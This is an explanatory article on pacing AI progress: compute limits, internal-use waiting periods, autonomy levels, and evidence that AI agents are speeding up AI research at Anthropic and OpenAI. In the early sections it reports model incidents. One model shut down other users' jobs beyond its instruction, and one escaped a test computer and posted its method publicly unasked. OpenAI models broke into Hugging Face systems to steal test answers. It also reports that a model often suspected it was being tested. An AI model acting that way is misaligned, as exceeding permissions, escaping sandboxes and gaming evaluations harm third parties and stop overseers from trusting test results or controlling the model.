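# Whether to slow AI development, AI deployment or AI autonomy

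## What can be slowed: capability, internal use, release and autonomy

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models learn from very large amounts of data to do many kinds of task, such as writing text and software, analysing images and operating a computer. Since at least 2023, researchers, company staff and lawmakers have argued about whether anyone should deliberately set the speed of some part of AI progress. Setting the speed in this way is now called *pacing*. The chosen speed may be slower than it would otherwise be, and may still be very fast.

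The definition needs the words "some part", because AI progress consists of several activities with separate controls. A company trains a model, puts it to work among its own staff and sells it to customers, and sooner or later somebody lets it act on their behalf. A rule can slow any one of these and leave the rest at full speed. Four quantities are worth keeping apart:

- *Frontier capability* is what the strongest existing models can do, whether or not anyone has released them.
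- *Internal use*, or internal deployment, is a developer's use of its own models, including unreleased ones, above all for AI research.
- *Public release* makes a model available to customers in general, as opposed to a few selected partners.
- *Autonomy* is how much an AI agent (a model that takes actions through software tools) does without a person deciding or approving each step. It goes together with *authority*, which is what the agent may do and decide: its access, its budget, its power to commit others.

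### From training to delegated authority

Claude Mythos Preview is a good example. Anthropic, a leading American developer, announced the model on 7 April 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the weeks before the announcement in some detail.

The first stage in developing a model is training, in which computers run examples through a network of simulated neurons and, when the output is wrong, adjust the strengths of the connections between them, the *weights*. A long first phase on broad data, called pretraining, is followed by post-training, which in this case turned the network into an assistant with the behaviour Anthropic wanted. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts. A limit on frontier capability would restrict training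 runs or the computing power available for training and research. Such a limit is harder to draft than it would have been a few years ago, because a cap that counted only pretraining would miss much of the recent gain in capability. The report found that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use.

Testing happens during training and continues afterwards. Anthropic ran its own tests and also gave the model to outside groups, including government organisations, to look for dangerous abilities in cyberattack, weapons and manipulation, and for signs that people could lose control of it. Testing supplies the evidence for deciding whether the model may go further, but performance in tests before deployment does not reliably predict behaviour in real use. In about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural test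 suite, Anthropic also found internal signs that the model was considering that it might be in a test.

Anthropic used to let staff start using a new model as soon as a version looked ready on the tests run during training. For Mythos Preview, the company added a 24-hour window in which only a small group could use the model while a team ran about a dozen quick checks, including a replay of a week of real internal coding requests. Research leaders reviewed the findings and lifted the restriction, and internal use began on 24 February.

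According to Anthropic, the worst behaviour emerged only after the window, during monitored internal use. There were a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model and all before Anthropic announced it. When a researcher asked one version to end a single evaluation job, it took down similar jobs belonging to all other users. Another version was told to break out of a secured test computer. It did so, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

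A limit on internal use applies after a model is trained and before it is released. Internal use matters because staff use each model to help build the next. One form of limit is a *waiting period*, a minimum time between finishing a model and using it for that work, which would extend Anthropic's gap from one day to months. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project (best known for the scenario *AI 2027*), suggests perhaps nine months. The starting point would need to be chosen carefully, because Anthropic's staff were already using early versions while the model was still in development.

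Six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic gave selected partners that maintain important software infrastructure access to the model, only for cybersecurity work. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, which is as useful to attackers as to defenders. Largely for that reason, Anthropic did not offer it to customers in general.

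A limit on public release acts at this step. The developer can impose it, as Anthropic did here, and Anthropic notes that its safety policy did not require the decision. A government can also impose it. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic suspended two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. A developer can suspend a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall a model once it has published the weights for anyone to download.

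The last stage is usually described as wider permission, when somebody connects the model to accounts, tools and money and stops checking each step. On one common scale, the user starts as operator, then becomes collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. A limit on autonomy keeps the agent at an earlier level or restricts what it can access. Such a limit can apply at any point in a model's life, including before release, because a model has permissions wherever it runs. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* shows that Anthropic's staff gave this model wider access and less frequent human attention than its predecessors because it had been reliable in early use. Mythos Preview therefore reached the last stage inside the company without a public release.

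### How the four come apart

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a starker case of capability without release. Two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just gone on sale. The other was more capable, and OpenAI described it as an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. After the incident OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. Even a strict limit on public release would never have applied to the prototype.

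The *internal-public gap* is the difference between the best model a developer uses itself and the best one the public can use. It can favour the public as well as the developer. Under the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule, customers could be using a new model while the company's own researchers still had to build the next one with an old model.

Release and autonomy can be separated just as easily. A company can sell a very strong model and only let it answer questions. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses this split to decide how much freedom to give an agent. Its scheme scores an agent separately on what it can do and what the organisation allows it to do. At the second of five permission levels, the agent only advises and people carry out every action. At the fifth, the agent makes and executes decisions within policies that people wrote in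 advance. The paper compares this to ordinary employment, where a person may be able to do a job alone and still need a signature first. The researchers work at the oil company ExxonMobil and applied the scheme to a data engineering agent in use there, which they rated highly for capability but deliberately held to a lower level of permission.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a research agent that may be technically able to write a valid order to a stockbroker but is not permitted to place it. The paper warns that describing an agent's role in its instructions may steer its behaviour, but a reliable limit must be enforced by the system that grants or refuses the action.

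The remaining combination is a weak model with wide authority. Zheng and colleagues argue that a system's capability should limit how much freedom an organisation gives it, and they would give a modest system more freedom only within a narrow scope. The advice is sound, but nothing technical stops a firm from ignoring it and leaving a cheap, outdated model unattended with access to its payment system. The harm from a mistake would then depend largely on what the firm has connected to the model. Zheng and colleagues point out that a coding agent's change to a software repository is easy to reverse, while a command to an industrial chemical process is not. Freezing frontier capability would not prevent such arrangements, because the models they use already exist.

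The quantities do affect one another, and a single jump in capability can increase autonomy while limiting release. Anthropic's staff gave Mythos Preview wider permissions because it was more reliable, but the company withheld it from the public because it was more dangerous.

### Why "pacing" became the word in dispute

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories say the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They argue that nobody can predict how much this will speed up AI progress, but that capability might outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, so society may need the option to buy time. They add that each company and country is under competitive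 pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They therefore ask the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

They do not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support, if needed.

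The statement was notable for who signed it. A copy saved on GitHub on the first day, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), lists 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. By 2 August there were 1,324 signatures, including that of Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence (Willison, 2026). Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the effort, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and that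 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording.

A tally that thezvi quotes, based on LinkedIn headcounts, estimates that just under 10% of Anthropic's employees signed the letter, along with about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The letter is better evidence of what many senior researchers fear than of what AI company employees in general think.

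An earlier letter was far more specific. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It said explicitly that it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general. The 2026 signatories asked for the means to slow automated AI research later, and named neither a threshold nor a duration. They work inside the laboratories, whereas the 2023 list of signatories began with academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

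That vagueness helped to gather signatures, but it leaves open what anyone would slow. The signatories' comments, which akrolsmir also saved, differ on this. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doubted whether automated research was the right target, or the only one. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that slowing down should mean shifting effort towards safety, without lowering the pace of research. Lauren Deason of Meta supported international cooperation to work out what the phrase means. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI worried that rules for public models alone would push the most advanced capabilities out of sight and "slow access without slowing the frontier".

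Policy analysts have since tried to define pacing. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, called the term vague and said it was an open question which research activities it should cover. IFP's own version would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research and encourage any company that crossed one to move computing power and staff towards serving customers or safety work. The AI Futures Project takes pacing to mean controlling when AI above a given capability level comes into existence. Yet its options act on different things: the share of computing power that goes to research, the age of the models that researchers may use, and the estimated risk a company imposes on the world.

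People also disagree about how much to slow down. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the letter, is thinking of a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate", in a comment that thezvi collected in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. The AI safety commentator Daniel Eth compared pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine to the back. Senator Bernie Sanders read the same letter as a request for "a pause button" and told the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to press it at once. In September the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws said, in a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) published, that coordinated pacing was probably the only mechanism that could prevent a catastrophe. Opponents of any slowdown give these differences little weight. They point to the money at stake, since Axios estimates that roughly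 40% of the US stock market is tied to AI, and to the risk of handing China the lead.

Two people can therefore both favour pacing even if one wants to stop training runs and the other wants more training, with older models doing the research. Before anyone can judge whether either is right, they need to know which limit slows what matters, what its downsides are, and whether anyone outside the companies can check it.

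## How AI used inside a laboratory speeds up the next model

Slowing internal use would achieve little unless a company's own models contribute a good deal to building the next ones. Building a leading model takes a long series of jobs, which OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (2026), described in September from its own experience. Researchers design an improvement, write tests to judge it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs and misbehaviour during training, and merge the ideas that work into the main training run. A failure at any point can hold up everything else. Until recently people did nearly all of this. AI agents now do a growing part of it, which closes a loop:

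1. A company finishes a model, or a usable early version of one, and gives it to its researchers.
2. Agents running on that model write code for experiments, start the runs, watch them for faults and analyse the results. Increasingly they also propose what to try next.
3. Researchers test more ideas each month and find more that work. Many of these are "compute multipliers", changes that let a training run reach a given level of capability with less computing power.
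4. The company trains its next model with the accumulated improvements, so the model arrives sooner or turns out stronger.
5. The new model takes over jobs that the old one could not do, and the cycle starts again.

A company with enough money and chips could go round this loop several times without releasing anything to the public. Release still helps indirectly, because customers' money pays for computing power, and some people argue that developers also need to learn from wide deployment. A waiting period would delay the move from the loop's first step to its second.

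Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes several cases of the second step. In one, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, Anthropic's model, some text and access to the computing cluster, and Claude worked through one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag responsible. This took about two hours, while a person would normally have needed two or three days.

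In a more ambitious trial, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

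### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

A loop of this kind does not have to run away. Better models make research faster, but the remaining improvements also become harder to find, and a small growth model shows how the two effects compete. Let *A* be the quality of a company's algorithms, meaning how much capability they get out of a given amount of computing power. Let *L* be research labour, human and AI together, and let *C* be the computing power available for experiments. The growth rate of *A* is then

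g = k · Lᵃ · C¹⁻ᵃ / Aᵇ

where *k* is a constant. The exponent *a*, between 0 and 1, is the weight of labour relative to experiments. If *a* is one half, doubling the labour while leaving the computers alone multiplies research effort by only about 1.4. The exponent *b* represents rising difficulty. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each doubling of *A* makes further growth harder by a factor of 2ᵇ.

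Before AI contributed much, *L* grew because companies hired people. Together with growth in computing power, this was enough to offset the rising difficulty and keep progress roughly steady. Research agents add a link from *A* back to *L*. Better algorithms make each agent cheaper to run, so the same computers can run more of them, and they make each agent more able. Suppose that every doubling of *A* multiplies AI labour by 2ˢ. Once AI does nearly all the research, and if computing power stays fixed, one doubling of *A* raises research effort by a factor of 2ᵃˢ and raises difficulty by a factor of 2ᵇ. The outcome depends on which is larger, and the ratio of the exponents is the *returns parameter*:

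r = a · s / b

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's 2025 analysis, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, centers on a parameter of this kind. In the simplest case, where *a* and *s* both equal 1, the parameter is the number of times the algorithms double in quality when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling in quality takes less time than the one before if the parameter is above 1, more time if it is below 1, and the same time if it equals 1.

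The table shows one case on each side, with invented numbers. In both, labour and experiments count equally (*a* = ½), a doubling of *A* quadruples AI labour (*s* = 2), and the first doubling takes six months. The cases differ only in difficulty, with *b* equal to ½ in the first and 1½ in the second.

| Doubling of *A* | Months needed if r = 2 | Months needed if r = ⅔ |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 |
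| Second | 4.2 | 8.5 |
| Third | 3 | 12 |
| Fourth | 2.1 | 17 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 24 |

Five doublings take about 17 months in the first case and more than five and a half years in the second. If the first column continued forever, its entries would add up to less than 21 months, so the equation implies infinitely good algorithms within that time, which is impossible. Algorithms presumably have a maximum efficiency, and *b* would rise as researchers approached it. The model is therefore much more useful for showing whether progress is speeding up or slowing down than for predicting where it ends.

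It also treats human and AI labour as interchangeable. If agents did 80% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, researchers would get only five times as much done, however good the agents became at their share. *r* is hard to estimate today because it describes research that AI does almost entirely. Companies can, however, measure how much AI has already sped up their work.

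### From lines of code to finished tasks

The largest figures are for code. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the amount of code without accounting for quality.

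Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, tried to convert the eightfold figure into research output. He assumed that a line of the new code is worth as much as a line written before 2025, and applied several standard economic models of how coding combines with other work. In all of them, coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Colleagues at METR disagree with him, and the result depends heavily on the assumption about code quality.

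In a March 2026 poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR had good reason to distrust such surveys when it reviewed an earlier one in May. It found that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative. METR also objected that Anthropic's risk argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

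The gain in speed can also be larger than the gain in value, because people with a fast assistant take on extra tasks that would not otherwise have been worth doing. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in its own survey of AI users. At Anthropic, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years, but nobody would have spent four years on it, so the company did not save four years of engineering work.

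A better measure is how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them. OpenAI updated its estimates in a November edition of *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that in October, agents working without human intervention completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied widely by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, and that OpenAI still considered humans central to AI development.

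The September figures showed the same unevenness. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown considerably, so the increase was not due to the agents alone.

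In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post by the commentator Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. Todd's projection extends far beyond the half-year of data it is based on.

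### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All these figures measure work done by or with AI, but the loop depends on whether the resulting models improve faster. The best evidence on this from outside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free in the analysis.

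METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. METR based this estimate partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure created by the research group Epoch AI that combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

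Other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress, though it called this estimate substantially uncertain. If Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as before, it would be improving them only about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed when it began in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though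 researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life".

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help competitors. METR warned that much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between capability and safety. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

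A doubling of overall progress would imply a far larger increase in research labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) reconstructs the calculation. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Capability grows through both training compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI. Better algorithms in turn depend on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or four to nine times.

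The labour gain needed rises further as research gets harder. Faster research uses up easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI has to contribute more and more to keep progress at the new speed. Cotra settles on a labour gain of about tenfold, as if each researcher had ten working days for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold from internal models. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because each step of her calculation has a wide margin of error and staff reports of this kind have been unreliable before.

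### Evidence that points the other way

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist gives a strong reason to doubt that coding agents caused the faster improvement in Anthropic's models. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in the middle or second half of 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak then to explain the change. Anthropic's models didn't speed up in 2024 but did so by a similar amount in late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement therefore doubled once, at different times, and Anthropic's speedup may be a delayed benefit of large-scale reasoning training.

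Epoch AI found a clear acceleration, mostly in programming and mathematics, that appeared to coincide with the first reasoning models. The objection would also explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers, since their earlier speed-up raises the baseline. METR's account is compatible with part of the objection, because METR thinks something other than AI assistance helped start the acceleration. Its reasons for believing that AI now sustains the acceleration are redacted, so outsiders cannot settle the point.

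The estimated acceleration also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged trend, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out because their scores continue along the steeper line. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data quite well. On that reading, a larger model explains part of the rise, and there is still a lasting acceleration, but it is smaller than METR's headline figure.

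Epoch AI saw no acceleration in August 2026, and its disagreement with Anthropic may come partly from what their two indexes contain. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear explanation, but his best guess is that Anthropic's index includes more coding and agent tasks, while progress in mathematics drives the top of Epoch's. He would watch Anthropic's more closely because coding agents would start the loop in which AI speeds up its own development. A company using coding agents to build better ones would show gains on those tasks first, but the gains might not extend to much else.

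Google DeepMind's figures are harder to reconcile with a strong feedback loop. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the company had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a company leader, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. His remark came without a comparable measurement, so the October result deserves more weight.

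These findings can all be true. A company can write many times more code without finishing many more research projects, and it can finish more projects without its models improving faster, if the extra projects were less valuable or if computing power was the constraint. Anthropic may also have handed over more of its research to agents than Google DeepMind has. There is strong evidence that agents do a great deal of research work, but the evidence that they have doubled the pace of progress comes mainly from one company, and most of it is secret.

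Models increasingly score close to the maximum on Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report from METR's tests of public models that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold

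Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, includes a warning threshold for AI speeding up AI research. As Cotra summarises the version in force since July 2026, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when two conditions hold. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capability advancing at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the speed-up must be plausibly attributable to the automation of AI research rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

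In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version that METR read gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

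By the time Anthropic filed to go public, it had begun to say that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra concludes from METR's assessment and the policy together that the company has already crossed it.

Her reading looks right if one accepts METR's central estimates. An index growing 1.9 times as fast falls slightly short of the policy's threshold, but the policy also covers acceleration that Anthropic expects, and METR found nothing obvious that would prevent more of it. The ratio could also be higher if measured against a period before AI contributed much, because METR's comparison period runs to October 2025, and AI may already have been helping by then. Someone who prefers the estimate of 1.4, or nostalgebraist's explanation of the trend, would conclude that Anthropic has not met the conditions. Anthropic makes the official judgement and holds most of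 the evidence.

### What could stall the loop

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, used the new evidence to reassess each link in the loop. His three links correspond to the three parts of the returns parameter. The first link, from more capable models to more research labour (*s*), was much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate rise in capability had produced a large rise in useful labour. He only slightly raised his estimate of the last link, from research effort to better models (1/*b*).

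He still sees a likely obstacle in the middle link, from labour to total research effort (*a*). On the strictest view of computing power as a bottleneck, extra labour achieves almost nothing unless the computers for experiments multiply too. A speed-up of about twofold from labour alone would rule that view out, but a shortage could still begin to matter later, as agents produce more ideas than the company can test. OpenAI also expects that computing power may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. Some algorithms may only show their advantage in very large training runs, in which case any number of small experiments would miss them.

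Human judgement may be the other constraint. Anthropic expects people to become the bottleneck if they cannot review code as fast as Claude produces it, and a rule requiring human approval would deliberately tighten that bottleneck. Choosing problems and deciding which results to trust also remain mostly human work. To see whether that is changing, Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate Claude that could see how each session turned out judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April. The test favours the models because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people had chosen badly, but the improvement over five months is still informative.

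Anthropic also argues that the loop needs less judgement than people suppose. Ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart. Most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well. Even if Claude never learned to choose well what to research, each person could direct far more work.

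The supply of chips or electricity could also be the constraint. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, progress levels off for such reasons, though Anthropic considers this unlikely. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica notes, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

Expectations were lower not long ago. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Davidson still thinks a feedback loop that keeps accelerating on fixed computing power is far from inevitable. Even without such a loop, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster, and he does not think society could handle that.

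## Limits on frontier training and research compute

Experiments run on computing power, or *compute*, as do the agents that increasingly design them. Restricting compute is therefore the most direct way to slow the growth of frontier capability, and one of the more practical. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself, explained why in a March 2026 essay on restraining AI. Only a few companies, among them TSMC and ASML, can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them, and a large data centre is hard to hide. Much of the trouble with compute limits arises because new algorithms are easy to hide.

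### Halts, caps and shares

The simplest limit is a halt, under which nobody may train a model stronger than the ones that already exist. The Future of Life Institute called for a six-month halt in 2023. Somebody has to decide when a halt ends, and Carlsmith thinks a plan with no conditions for resuming is less likely to win support. He also thinks the main purpose of stopping is to give safety researchers time, and they need real AI systems to study and use.

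A cap on training compute is milder, since companies may keep training as long as no single run uses more than a set amount. But algorithms improve. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a company training at the cap would after two years get results that used to take eight times as much compute. To hold capability constant, a regulator would have to halve the cap every eight months and count post-training as well as pretraining.

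A required share applies to however much compute a company has. If at least 70% must go to serving customers, training runs, experiments and research agents must all fit into the rest. The company can still earn money from most of its chips, so a required share costs it much less than switching them off.

### The AI Futures Project's 70/25 proposal

The most detailed plan of this type comes from the AI Futures Project, which published it in August 2026, a week after the employees' open letter. As a stopgap, the US government would first require the leading companies to spend 100% of their compute on *external inference*, which means running existing models for customers. Any chips that customers didn't need would sit idle. This would halt frontier training entirely, and the group thinks the government could impose it with very little preparation. If catastrophic capabilities still seem far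 enough away, the group would skip this step.

Training would then resume, but companies would have to devote at least 70% of their compute to external inference and at least 25% to safety research that they publish. That leaves at most 5% for everything that makes models more capable, including training, experiments and running research agents. Companies could also meet the safety requirement by donating compute to outside nonprofits. The group's alternative at this stage is an age limit on the models that researchers use.

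The publication requirement is meant to solve the problem of defining safety research. Most research on leading models improves both safety and capability to some degree, and a company knows far more about its own projects than a regulator does, so an official who had to approve each project as "safety" would lose many arguments. If the company has to publish the work, the official only needs to check that it did so. The company also has little reason to use its safety share to look for a better training method, because it would pay the whole cost of the discovery and then have to share it with all its competitors.

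But companies would also keep their best code out of the published experiments, and safety research on outdated code is less useful. The AI Futures Project would therefore let companies withhold some things by prior agreement, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and let researchers appeal for further exceptions. It would start with a safety share of about 5%, small enough to do no harm even if companies spent all of it on capability, and raise it to 25% once the rules seemed to be working.

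The group is confident that aggressive limits should begin at about the point it calls *Automated Coder*, when a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median estimates for that point range from 2027 to 2030. Some members think starting aggressive limits now would clearly be good and others think it would be neutral or slightly good, but they all want the government to start trying out moderate limits.

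### How much a fivefold cut would slow progress

Suppose a company now spends 50% of its compute on making its models more capable. Under the 70/25 rule it may spend 5%. The AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety work also advances capability as much as another 5% would, for a total of 10%. Capability research has then lost four fifths of its compute. If the speed of progress goes with the square root of that compute, the slowdown is

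√(50 / 10) = √5 ≈ 2.2

and a year's worth of progress takes about 27 months.

The 50% is a round number for illustration, though *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that AI laboratories often put a large part of their compute into experiments. The result depends more on the spillover from safety research. With no spillover, capability research would fall to 5% of compute and progress would slow by a factor of 3.2. If companies managed to use the entire safety share to advance capabilities, capability research would have 30% of compute and progress would slow by a factor of only 1.3. Most of the rule's effect therefore depends on whether publication discourages companies from labelling capability research as safety research.

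The square root is also an assumption. It amounts to holding labour constant and setting *a* to one half in the earlier growth equation, which gives research labour and compute for experiments equal weight. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute in AI research, and its two models gave opposite results. In the baseline model the two were strong substitutes, which would let a company make up for lost chips with more labour. In the model that accounted for how large frontier experiments have become, they were hardly substitutable at all. If progress were proportional to compute, the cut in the example would make it five times slower.

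Labour would also shrink in a laboratory where agents did most of the work, because the agents run on the same restricted chips. With a fifth of the compute for experiments and a fifth of the agents, research in the equation again slows to a fifth of its previous speed. A compute share would therefore be more effective the more of its research a company had automated.

However, total compute keeps growing. A company that triples its compute every year has five times as much after about a year and a half. If its researchers' share was cut from 50% to 10%, they would then have as much compute as before the cut. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the length of task that AI agents can complete and concludes that it grows in proportion to the growth of compute. In this model, which rules out runaway progress from software alone, a one-time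 cut sets a company back but does not permanently change its rate of improvement. To keep progress slow, the government would have to tighten the limits on shares repeatedly or limit the number of chips.

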